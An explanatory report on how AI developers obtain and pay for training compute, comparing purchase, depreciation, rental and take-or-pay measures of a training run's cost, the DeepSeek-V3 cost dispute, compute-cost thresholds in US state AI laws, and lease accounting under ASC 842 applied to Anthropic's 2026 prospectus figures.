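# Counting an AI developer's training budget when its clusters are leased rather than owned

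## How AI developers obtain the computers they train on

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, need very large numbers of specialized computers, and several of the biggest do not own the ones they use. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rent nearly all their computers from companies including Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. xAI, which makes the Grok models and now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, built its own data centers. When one company buys a machine and another trains a model on it, both record the cost in their accounts, under different headings and often in different years. Interpreting those figures as a measure of training cost therefore requires knowing how the developer got its machines.

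### Accelerators, clusters and training runs

AI developers train their models on accelerators, processors built for AI arithmetic. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common. Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has the Trainium. Because these chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress, explains the conversion in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit compares rated speeds, and real performance varies with the job.

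A training cluster is a set of accelerators networked well enough to train one model together, so a developer with a million accelerators spread over a dozen sites may not have a million-accelerator cluster.

Developers use their accelerators for training runs, experiments and inference. A training run is one continuous effort to train one model, during which the chips repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers as it processes data. Experiments are trials, mostly much smaller, that help researchers decide what to put into that run. Inference is running a finished model to answer users. A developer's computing bill usually covers all three, so the training budget is only part of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 capacity at roughly half research and training, half inference. Epoch AI's earlier work on 2024 found that most of the research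 and training capacity went to research and experiments rather than final training runs.

### Capital and operating expenditure

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years, such as chips and buildings. Operating expenditure is the cost of running the business day to day, such as wages, electricity, and rented computers.

In its work on chip ownership, Epoch AI assumes that a current GPU costs $30,000 to $40,000 or more to buy, and that renting costs about $2 an hour for an H100 and $3 for the newer Blackwell generation. A company that buys a chip for $35,000 records $35,000 of capex at once, then charges that sum against its profits over several years as depreciation. A company that rents the same chip for a thousand hours at $3 records $3,000 of expense and no capex.

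### From hourly rental to ownership

AI developers can rent computers by the hour, buy them outright, or use one of several arrangements in between. These arrangements differ in how much the developer commits to in advance, which largely determines who loses money when machines sit idle.

| Arrangement | What the developer promises | Who buys the accelerators | Who bears the cost of idle machines |
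|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly cloud rental | Payment for the hours it uses | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Multi-year reserved capacity | A minimum payment over the term | Cloud company | Developer during the term, cloud company afterwards |
| Leased chips in a leased building | Rent for the chips and, separately, for the space | A leasing company, mostly with lenders' money | Developer during the lease, the chips' owner afterwards |
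| Ownership | The purchase price, or repayment of the debt behind it | Developer, sometimes with outside investors | Developer |

Under hourly rental, the developer takes machines when it needs them and hands them back afterwards, and the cloud company has to find the next customer. At $3 an hour, a $35,000 chip must be rented for about 11,700 hours, or sixteen months without a gap, to earn back its purchase price, not counting electricity, buildings or staff. This is tolerable when many small customers come and go, but it works badly for a large training run, because the cloud company would have to keep a whole cluster free until somebody asked for it. At the same hourly price, 50,000 idle accelerators forgo about $108 million of rent in a month. The developer avoids the risk of idle machines but is exposed to price changes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026)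 reported in May that hourly GPU prices had risen about 30% that year.

Large developers reserve capacity for years. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI reportedly rents mostly through long-term cloud contracts, so the same chips stay in its fleet for several years. Such contracts are often take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. This commitment gives the supplier the confidence to buy the chips and shifts the risk of idle chips to the developer. The supplier still bears the risk that the customer goes bankrupt before the term ends, or that nobody wants the old chips afterward.

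Anthropic owes much of its committed cloud spending regardless of usage, while many of its own customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to its stock-market prospectus (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The risk of paying for computers it doesn't need has so far been mostly theoretical because, according to the same prospectus, Anthropic has consistently had more demand than capacity. Anthropic has also built software that assigns jobs across different suppliers and types of chip (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), so it can reuse a machine when one job no longer needs it, as long as there is enough work in total.

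Shorter commitments lower the risk and raise the price. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense for the third quarter of 2026 was $9.9 billion, including $5 billion of short-term commitments, according to a Chinese business news report, TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). The short-term capacity cost markedly more than the same kind under multi-year agreements.

In a newer arrangement, the developer leases the chips and the building separately instead of renting them as a bundle from a cloud company. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such deal. A special-purpose vehicle (a company set up to borrow money, buy assets and lease them to a user) buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Other companies borrow to build the data centers and rent them to Fluidstack, an operator, which supplies the space to Anthropic.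 Anthropic's rent repays the lenders on the chips, and Fluidstack's rent repays the lenders on the buildings. Broadcom, which supplies TPU systems, has promised to cover part of the chip lenders' losses if Anthropic defaults. This credit support protects the lenders, but Anthropic still owes its usual rent when business is slow.

Separate leases also create a risk that a cloud contract can hide, since the leases for chips, power and buildings may run for different lengths of time. Anthropic's chip leases last five years, while some of its power and facility agreements last twenty (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Anthropic will have to fill those buildings with new hardware several times or pay for empty ones.

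A company that owns its computers bears all the risk, including the risk that faster chips will make them uneconomic. In return, it decides how to use them and can rent them to others. In 2026, for example, xAI agreed to rent an entire data center, Colossus 1, to Anthropic.

Companies can also combine these arrangements. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds, younger companies that mainly rent out accelerators, and provides it to its own customers. Oracle leases its data centers and spends most of its capex on the equipment inside. Meta owns a very large fleet and still rents from Google and from CoreWeave, the largest neocloud. Among the companies in such a chain that have promised to pay regardless of use, the one nearest the end user bears the cost of an idle machine.

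### Who owns the accelerators

The best public figures on ownership come from a dataset that the research group Epoch AI launched in April 2026 with *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (the largest data center companies, here Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, while CoreWeave had around 850,000.

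OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing capacity they use. Epoch AI estimates, largely from data on electrical power and spending, that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Both figures are uncertain by several hundred thousand. Epoch AI notes that xAI, before SpaceX acquired it, was the only major stand-alone developer that owned most of its capacity, about 550,000 H100-equivalents.

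No public register lists who owns AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many each chipmaker has sold, mainly from the chipmakers' reported revenue, and then divides them among buyers. Nvidia has said repeatedly that its four or five biggest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using financial analysts' estimates, which put Microsoft's share of Nvidia's data center revenue at about 21%, and checks the result against each buyer's capital expenditure. It assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, and it infers xAI's holdings from the capacity of xAI's data centers. Because many of these inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with different values and reports the range of results. For Google's TPUs, the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

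The broad finding that a few companies own most of the chips, and that OpenAI and Anthropic own very few, does not depend on any one of these guesses. The hyperscalers' exact share is less certain. Epoch AI first put it at about two-thirds. In mid-April 2026 it corrected an error that had counted about a million H100-equivalents of Oracle's twice and inflated the world total by around 5%, according to its change log (Epoch AI, 2026). An error of that size would lower a 71% share to 68%, so the correction probably accounts for most of the difference.

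Epoch AI also defines "ownership" loosely. It attributes rented chips to the cloud company that provides them. Where outside investors own part of a data center, as they do at xAI's second Memphis site, it attributes all of it to the technology company. The figures are meant to show who controls the machines, and Epoch AI advises against using them to work out which assets are on each company's books. It counts chips when the maker records the sale, which can be months before they run. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million would have been operating if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two.

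At the end of November 2026, the published series still ended at the fourth quarter of 2025. Quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If that pace held, chipmakers sold more capacity in 2026 than in all previous years combined. Some of the new chips also don't fit the existing categories well. The TPUs that Anthropic leases from a special-purpose vehicle belong to neither Google nor Anthropic. Epoch AI has said it will revisit its rule of assigning every TPU to Google.

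### Why capex is not a training budget

According to Global Data Center Hub's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment (its capex) in the first half of 2026 and $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, more than eighteen times as much. Treating capex as the training budget would badly underestimate the company, which was already using capacity equal to more than a million H100s at the start of the year. Even at a deliberately low price of $10,000 per H100-equivalent, that hardware would have cost its buyers about $12 billion.

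The suppliers' capex, by contrast, overstates the developer's training budget. Google's capex of about $90 billion in 2025 paid for search, advertising, its own AI models and thousands of cloud customers, as well as for Anthropic. A large minority of Amazon's goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Even the part that buys accelerators for one developer covers several years of use, including many training runs and the experiments and inference around them. Adding the supplier's capex to the developer's rent would count the same machines twice, because the supplier recovers the capex through the rent.

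The $8.9 billion comes closer, since it measures what Anthropic paid for computing in those six months. But it covers inference and experiments as well as training runs, and it mixes cheap long-term capacity with expensive short-term capacity. Pricing one training run requires knowing how many accelerators it used, for how many hours, and on what terms the developer had them.

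## Four ways to price the same training run

For a given type of chip, the size of a training run is measured in chip-hours, the number of accelerators multiplied by the hours they spend on it. The run's cost in dollars is harder to state because people define it differently. It can mean the price of the whole cluster, the value the cluster loses during the run, the rent on the chip-hours, or everything the developer promised to pay to get the machines. The largest of these figures can be about thirty times the smallest.

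### An illustrative run

The inputs are hypothetical round numbers. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators costs $50,000 per accelerator, including servers and networking but not the building. The run uses the whole cluster for 90 days. The hardware loses its value evenly over five years (straight-line depreciation). The cluster draws 150 megawatts (MW), and electricity costs $70 per megawatt-hour (MWh). The same accelerators rent for $3 an hour each, and a developer can secure them with a three-year take-or-pay contract that covers every hour of the term.

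| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | Accelerators × installed price | How much money must somebody raise before training starts? | $5.0 billion |
| Depreciation plus energy | Purchase price × (length of run ÷ useful life) + power × hours × electricity price | How much hardware value and electricity does the run use up? | $0.27 billion |
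| Rental price | Accelerators × hours of run × hourly rent | What would the same chip-hours cost on the rental market? | $0.65 billion |
| Minimum payment | Accelerators × hours in contract × hourly rent × share of hours committed | How much does the developer owe even if it never trains anything? | $7.9 billion |

The purchase price is 100,000 times $50,000, or $5 billion. This is a poor measure of what one run costs, because it stays the same whether the run lasts a day or a year. It does show who can afford to start, since the developer, its supplier or their lenders must provide the whole sum first.

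Ninety days is 4.9% of the hardware's five-year life, so the run costs $247 million in depreciation. At 150 MW, it also uses 324,000 MWh of electricity, which adds $23 million. The total is $269 million, or about $1.25 for each of the run's 216 million chip-hours. An owner would use this figure to decide whether a run is worth doing on machines it already has.

At $3 an hour, those 216 million chip-hours rent for $648 million. An outsider can calculate this rental price without knowing who owns the machines, so it is convenient for comparing developers. It is also close to what a renting developer spends on a run, as long as the assumed rate is near its contract rate and the developer has other work for the machines before and after the run.

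The minimum payment covers 26,280 hours, or three years, at $3 an hour, which comes to $78,840 for each accelerator and $7.9 billion for the cluster. This exceeds the purchase price because the supplier must also pay for buildings, electricity, staff and borrowing, and wants a profit. The cluster could complete twelve consecutive runs of this length in three years, so charging the whole contract to one run makes sense only if the machines would otherwise be idle. Whether accountants classify the contract as a lease affects where the commitment appears in the developer's accounts, but not the amount due.

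### Testing the inputs against 2026 prices

The rent matters most, and it rose sharply in 2026. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which uses a monthly survey of buyers and sellers by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that one-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Prices for newer chips rose faster. The investor Tunguz reported that the hourly price of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, went from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later. For the illustrative run, that increase would raise the rental price from $499 million to $1.07 billion with no change in the chips, the hours or the model.

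Posted prices in the autumn were even higher. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, put the median on-demand price of the newest group of chips at $5.45 an hour in November, compared with $1.60 for chips released from 2020 to 2023. The newest group includes a gaming card as well as data center chips such as the B200, so its median is only a rough guide to what a training cluster costs.

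Large developers seldom pay on-demand prices. Their long-term contracts often cover 50 or 100 MW at a time, according to SemiAnalysis, and the two sides negotiate the price privately. A rate of $3 is plausible for a recent chip on a multi-year contract but probably too low for capacity that a developer needs next month, which fits Anthropic's experience of paying markedly more for short-term machines.

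The installed price of $50,000 is harder to check because published prices cover different amounts of equipment. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that putting a chip into a server multiplies its price by about 1.64, and that networking the servers into a cluster multiplies the result by about 1.23. If the usual price of $30,000 to $40,000 for a current GPU refers to a bare chip, the installed price is therefore $61,000 to $81,000. If it already includes the chip's share of a server, the installed price is $37,000 to $49,000. SemiAnalysis reported that server makers also raised their prices in early 2026 as memory became scarce, by more than their own costs had risen, so $50,000 may be low. Each additional $10,000 per accelerator adds $1 billion to the purchase price but only $49 million to the depreciation of a 90-day run.

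Electricity is a small part of a run's cost by comparison. The same firm equates 50 MW with about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or 2.1 kilowatts per chip, so 100,000 of them would draw roughly 208 MW instead of 150. That adds $9 million. Doubling the electricity price in the original example adds $23 million. Whether a cluster gets built can still depend on power.

### Chip life and idle time

Depreciation depends on guesses about how long the chips will remain useful and how much of that time they will be busy. If a cluster is busy only 70% of the time, the depreciation counted for each busy day has to include a share from the idle days. The table shows the $269 million figure recalculated under different assumptions. For simplicity, the figures assume that idle machines use no electricity.

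| Useful life | Always busy | Busy 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $434 million | $610 million |
| 4 years | $331 million | $463 million |
| 5 years | $269 million | $375 million |
| 6 years | $228 million | $316 million |

By March 2026, SemiAnalysis was seeing customers renew H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed two or three years before. Investors had argued about chip life throughout 2025, and many expected H100 rents to collapse once the faster Blackwell chips arrived. Financial analysts had also criticized cloud companies that spread the cost of their chips over six years. An old chip is worth running for as long as its rent exceeds the cost of powering and housing it, so high rents lengthen its useful life. The renewals are decent evidence for a life of five or six years, though they come from a severe shortage, and a glut would shorten the lives of the same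 chips.

Idle time has a similar effect on a renter with a take-or-pay contract. If the developer uses 70% of the hours it pays for, each useful hour costs $4.29 instead of $3, and the run costs $926 million. If it uses the cluster only for this run, each useful hour costs $36.50 and the run costs the full $7.9 billion.

How much idle time to charge to a run is partly a matter of judgment. The cost of a big run includes weeks when the developer keeps a cluster empty so that the run can start on schedule, but not weeks when the machines have no work because customers left.

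Some delays happen during the run itself, when chips fail and the developer has to restart from a saved copy of the model. Cottier and colleagues cite one or two failures a week on the 384 chips that trained BLOOM, an open language model from 2022. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every 20 to 40 minutes. The rate may be much higher or lower with newer hardware and software. Each extra day on the illustrative cluster costs $7.2 million in rent.

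### Estimates for models up to 2023

The most thorough public attempt to price real training runs is still the one by Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI and Stanford University. They began with a database of 796 notable AI models and kept the 276 from October 2015 to the end of 2023 with training compute estimates. From these they chose the 41 that had ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at their release. They also collected 142 historical prices for 24 kinds of hardware, 52 for purchase and 90 for rental.

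Their depreciation method differs from the straight line in the example. They assumed that hardware loses value at the rate at which newer chips give more performance per dollar, which they put at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. A chip worth $100 at the start of a year is then worth about $72 at the end of it. For a run that is short compared with the life of the chip, the formula is:

Hardware cost ≈ value of each chip when training starts × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

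There are 8,760 hours in a year, and the last two factors multiply to 0.32, the yearly rate at which the chips are losing value when the run begins. For the illustrative cluster when new, the formula gives $397 million of depreciation, compared with $247 million under the straight-line method. If the same run started two years later, the formula would give $209 million. This method is sensible for machines that lose most of their value early, but it assumes a steady decline, and the rent on three-year-old chips rose in early 2026.

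By this method, with energy included, the cost of training frontier models grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). At rental prices it grew 2.5-fold a year, so the choice of method hardly affects the growth rate. An earlier version of the work, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), covered 45 models and gave a rate of 2.6-fold a year at rental prices.

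Rental-based estimates of training cost came out about twice as high, on average, as estimates based on hardware depreciation and energy. For OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, Cottier and colleagues put depreciation plus energy at $40 million. Stanford's AI Index had estimated about $78 million for the same run, using rental prices. Cottier and colleagues estimated that buying the hardware would have cost $800 million, twenty times their figure for depreciation and energy.

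Rent covers several costs that the depreciation figure leaves out, including interest on the money that bought the chips, the building, and the staff who run it. It also has to cover the time machines sit idle and the supplier's profit. For the illustrative run, the rental price is $379 million more than depreciation and energy. If the cluster's owner pays 10% a year on $5 billion, interest for 90 days comes to $123 million. If the cluster is busy 70% of the time, idle days add another $106 million. That leaves about $150 million for the building, the staff and the profit. The 10% and the 70% are assumptions, but with figures like these, a gap of this size could arise without the supplier charging an extortionate price.

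Neither method is very precise for a single model. Cottier and colleagues consider their depreciation estimates for models trained on GPUs accurate to within a factor of three or four, mostly because outsiders have to guess the chip-hours and the price of the chips. They could check their results against reported spending for only two models. For OPT-175B, a 2022 language model, Meta's logbook implies a cost of $1.98 million, compared with estimates of $1.5 million by rent and $0.7 million by depreciation. For BLOOM, the project's budget and the final run's share of its energy use imply about $1.2 million, compared with estimates of $2 million by rent and $0.8 to $0.9 million by depreciation.

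Cottier and colleagues recommend using depreciation wherever the data allow it, since most frontier developers owned their hardware or had private deals well below list price. The case for depreciation is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. They have private deals, but even a discounted rent has to cover the supplier's interest and buildings. The $40 million figure for GPT-4 is an estimate of how much value Microsoft's machines lost while OpenAI used them, not of what OpenAI paid to use them.

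All of these figures cover only the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much computing as the final run, with a median of 2.2, once experiments, failed attempts and later adjustments are included. Counting this extra computing brought GPT-4's hardware cost to about $90 million. Pay for researchers and engineers, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of total development cost for the four models they examined in detail.

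If the trend held, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion in depreciation and energy to train by the start of 2027. At the illustrative price, a 90-day run would need roughly 240,000 new accelerators to cost that much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that developers were likely to spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. Estimates for named models have been lower. The 2025 edition of the AI Index put Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, at about $170 million at rental prices. That is a little over twice the rental figure for GPT-4, released sixteen months earlier, whereas growth of 2.5-fold a year would have more than tripled it. Llama 3.1 405B is only one model, though, and may not have been the most expensive of its year.

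### The DeepSeek-V3 dispute

In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, along with a technical report that put the model's training cost at about $5.6 million. Many readers took this as the price of building a rival to the best American models. To get the figure, DeepSeek multiplied 2.79 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The report stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

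Soon afterwards, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, had spent well over $500 million on GPUs. Both figures can be right, because the $5.6 million is the price of renting GPUs for a single run, while SemiAnalysis estimated the purchase price of all the GPUs the two companies owned. Some commentators nevertheless concluded that the $5.6 million was false.

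DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips for 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At an assumed $40,000 per installed chip, that cluster would cost $82 million. Over a five-year life, depreciation for the run comes to about $2.5 million, and electricity at the example's rates adds $0.3 million. The published rental figure is about twice the depreciation figure, the same ratio that Cottier and colleagues found on average. The minimum payment doesn't apply because DeepSeek used chips that its own group had bought.

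The assumed rent of $2 was reasonable. At the March 2026 price for a one-year H100 contract, the run would cost $6.6 million. Including research raises the figure more. Cottier and colleagues' median multiplier for total development, 2.2, takes the estimate at $2 to about $12 million, and their upper figure of four takes it to $22 million. Even $22 million is a small fraction of $500 million. The rest went on chips that could serve customers, train other models and run the hedge fund's own research for years afterwards.

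$5.6 million is a fair estimate of what another company would have paid to rent the computers if it already knew exactly how to train V3. Reaching DeepSeek's position would have required a research team, a stock of chips and several years.

### Cost thresholds in law

Lawmakers ran into the same problem when they tried to regulate only expensive models. If a law counted what each developer actually spent, two companies could train identical models and only one model would be covered, because one company owned its chips and the other didn't. California's Senate Bill 1047 avoided this by pricing every run as though the developer had rented the computers.

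According to AGORA's text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers were to calculate the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. An altered version of such a model counted separately if the additional training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million, calculated the same way. The dollar threshold was meant to exclude models from small companies, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

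New York's legislature adopted almost the same rule in June 2025. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined "compute cost" as the cost of the final training run at the average published price of cloud computing in the United States when training began. A model counted as a frontier model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and its compute cost exceeded $100 million. The main duties fell on developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. The act also covered models made by distillation (using a large model to train a smaller one) if the smaller model's compute cost exceeded $5 million. DeepSeek-V3's published cost was slightly above that threshold, which would have applied if DeepSeek had distilled the model from a frontier model.

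Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed at 16-bit precision. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours. That comes to $87 million at the owner's illustrative cost of $1.25 an hour and $163 million at a rent of $2.35. A rule based on actual spending would have covered only the renter. The rental rule covered both, along with any developer that gets a discount because its supplier is also an investor.

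The rule's weak point was determining the market price. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s offered at $1.38 to $12.29 an hour, so the same 69 million chip-hours would cost between $96 million and $853 million. An average narrows the range, but somebody must still decide which providers to include and whether to weight them by size. Published prices are also a poor record of what large customers pay, since most rental business is done under private contracts.

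Timing could matter as much. A developer that began training on B200s in early March 2026 could have reported less than half the compute cost of one that began in late April with the same plan. A fixed number of operations also gets cheaper as chips improve. On a chip twice as fast as the H100 at $3 an hour, 10²⁶ operations would cost $104 million, barely enough to meet the $100 million test. California's bill would have raised that dollar amount with inflation, making the test even harder to meet. The state could have changed the number of operations from 2027, but not the dollar test.

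The laws that states have since enacted do not use compute cost. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026 according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but imposes its heavier duties based on revenue. Those duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York adopted the same test when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment in March 2026 to the RAISE Act, which she had signed in December 2025. The amended text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the 2025 definitions. Illinois then enacted a law that uses both thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect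 on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act also relies on operations, with a lower threshold of 10²⁵ for presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

Revenue is easier to establish than compute cost, because companies already calculate it and auditors check it. It also doesn't depend on who owns the chips. But it is a looser measure of training spending. A well-funded developer with few customers could spend $650 million on a run and escape the heavier duties, while xAI's revenue now counts together with SpaceX's.

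Counting operations also requires deciding which stages of training to include. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act count the original run plus fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adjust a model's behavior later in training, whereas New York's 2025 text counted only the cost of the final run. Outsiders cannot easily check the number of operations either. By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), directs the department to consider whether a developer can tell before training that it will be covered, and whether anyone else can verify the answer.

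## When a cloud contract counts as a lease

A developer's accountants treat a multi-year contract for rented computers as either a lease or a purchase of services. The treatment determines whether the machines appear on the developer's balance sheet (the statement of what a company owns and owes) and which table of the accounts lists the future payments. US companies follow ASC 842, a standard the Financial Accounting Standards Board issued in 2016. Companies had kept most ordinary leases off their balance sheets under the previous rules, and the board wanted investors to see them.

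### The test

Under ASC 842, a contract contains a lease if it gives the customer control of an identified physical asset for a period of time in exchange for payment. The contract's title makes no difference, so a "cloud services agreement" can contain a lease. Accountants apply the test when the two sides sign and repeat it only if the terms change.

The first test is whether the contract has an identified asset. The contract can name the asset, such as a particular data hall (a room of servers), or identify it implicitly if the supplier has only one asset that could fulfill the contract. A hall inside a larger data center qualifies because it is physically distinct. A share of an asset's capacity, such as 30% of the traffic on a fiber-optic cable, does not qualify unless it is nearly all of the capacity.

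An asset doesn't count as identified if the supplier has a substantive right to swap it for another. The right is substantive only if the supplier could use it in practice throughout the term and would gain more from a swap than it would cost. A right to replace broken servers or install upgrades is not enough. A customer that cannot readily tell whether the right is substantive has to assume that it isn't, which makes doubtful contracts more likely to count as leases.

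The customer must also have the right to substantially all of the economic benefit from using the asset during the term. The standard gives no percentage, but accountants commonly use 90%. A developer with sole use of the chips in a hall meets this condition. If another customer has the same chips for half of each day, neither customer meets it.

Finally, the customer must have the right to direct the asset's use, which for accelerators mostly means choosing which jobs run and when. The supplier can still operate the building, repair the machines and set limits that protect its property, such as a cap on power draw. If the contract fixes all the important decisions in advance, the customer has control only if it operates the asset itself or if its design of the asset determined those decisions.

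One contract can contain both a lease and services. A developer might lease the chips in a data hall and buy electricity, security and technical support from the same supplier for a single monthly fee. The developer can split the fee between the lease and the services, or treat all of it as a lease payment. Two developers with identical contracts can therefore report different lease payments.

### Three example contracts

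Hourly cloud instances normally count as services rather than leases. An instance is a virtual machine that the supplier's software sets up on whichever physical server has room. The supplier may run other customers' work on the same server and can put the next instance on a different one. The customer records the hours it uses as an expense and owes nothing afterward. Even if the customer rented one particular server by the hour, the lease would be short enough to leave off the balance sheet.

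Suppose a developer reserves a named hall of 20,000 accelerators for five years. The supplier may replace failed chips but may not move the developer elsewhere. Nobody else can use the hall, and the developer decides what runs there. This contract contains a lease, even though the supplier's staff look after the machines. It would contain one even if the developer left the chips idle, because the test depends on the developer's rights, not on how it uses them.

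A contract for a guaranteed quantity of chips is harder to classify. Suppose the supplier promises 20,000 accelerators of a given type for five years and may place them anywhere. A cloud company with several hundred thousand identical chips might gain by moving one customer to make room for another. If its software keeps the cost of such moves low, the right to swap is substantive and the contract is a purchase commitment. A neocloud with only one suitable data center has the same contractual right but nowhere to move the customer, so its contract probably contains a lease. The size of the order also matters, because a supplier can easily relocate 200 chips but needs another empty cluster of the same size to move 20,000 that work together.

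How a contract appears in the accounts also depends on how long it binds the two sides. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists two of Anthropic's deals as a twenty-year lease of a data center campus in Kentucky and a cloud agreement with SpaceX at $1.25 billion a month. The cloud agreement runs to May 2029, but after an initial period either side can end it on 90 days' notice. From then on, Anthropic is committed to only about three months of payments at any time, or $3.75 billion.

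### Where the payments appear

A company adds a lease to its balance sheet on the day the supplier makes the asset available, which can be years after signing. Until then, it describes large signed leases in the notes to its accounts. When the lease begins, the company records a debt equal to the present value of the remaining payments and an asset of similar size for the right to use the machines. It may leave leases of twelve months or less off the balance sheet.

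Accountants then classify the lease as finance or operating. A finance lease is economically close to buying the asset with borrowed money. A lease is a finance lease if it meets any of these conditions:

- ownership passes to the customer by the end of the term
- the customer is reasonably certain to use an option to buy the asset
- the term covers a major part of the asset's remaining economic life (commonly 75%)
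- the present value of the payments is substantially all of the asset's value (commonly 90%)
- the asset is so specialized that the supplier would have no other use for it afterward

Every other lease is an operating lease. A five-year lease covers 83% of the life of a chip that lasts six years, but only 17% of the life of a building that lasts thirty. A developer that leases the two separately could easily have a finance lease for the chips and an operating lease for the building.

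A company records nothing on its balance sheet when it signs a purchase commitment. It lists the minimum payments in the notes if they are large enough to matter, and records an expense as the supplier delivers the service.

Suppose the 20,000 accelerators in the named hall are worth $1 billion installed. The developer pays $250 million for the chips at the end of each year for five years, and its interest rate is 10%. The present value of the payments is $948 million, or 95% of the chips' value, so this is a finance lease. The table applies the other treatments to the same payments.

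| | Finance lease | Operating lease | Purchase commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the notes before the machines are ready | $1.25 billion | $1.25 billion | $1.25 billion |
| Debt on the balance sheet on the first day | $948 million | $948 million | None |
| Expense in the first year | $284 million | $250 million | $250 million |
| Expense in the fifth year | $212 million | $250 million | $250 million |
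| Capex | None | None | None |

Under the finance lease, the developer writes off $190 million of the asset each year and records interest expense, which falls from $95 million in the first year to $23 million in the last. Companies usually report interest separately from operating costs. A developer that replaces cloud contracts with finance leases may therefore show a smaller computing expense without paying any less.

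None of the three treatments adds to capex in the cash flow statement. Even under a finance lease, where the developer uses the chips for most of their lives, it reports repayments of the lease debt as financing, alongside loan repayments.

The phrase "off-balance-sheet" can mislead. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written before the company published its prospectus, used it for the reported plan behind Anthropic's leased TPUs, in which a special-purpose vehicle borrows about $36 billion to buy the chips. That borrowing stays off Anthropic's balance sheet as long as Anthropic doesn't control the vehicle, but Anthropic must record its own obligation to pay five years of rent once the lease begins.

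### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public prospectus for its stock-market listing, with the Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. The filing covered the accounts to the end of June. Amendments on November 2 and November 10 added the third quarter and a total for all commitments.

| Line | Amount | Period or date |
|---|---|---|
| Capex | $482 million | First half of 2026 |
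| Compute and infrastructure expense | $8.945 billion | First half of 2026 |
| Purchase commitments | About $265.6 billion | June 30 |
| Leases signed but not yet begun | About $321.4 billion | June 30 |
| Minimum payments under new or amended agreements | About $245 billion | After June 30 |
| All purchase commitments and leases | About $895.4 billion | November 2 amendment |
| All purchase commitments and leases | $900.9 billion | November 10 amendment |

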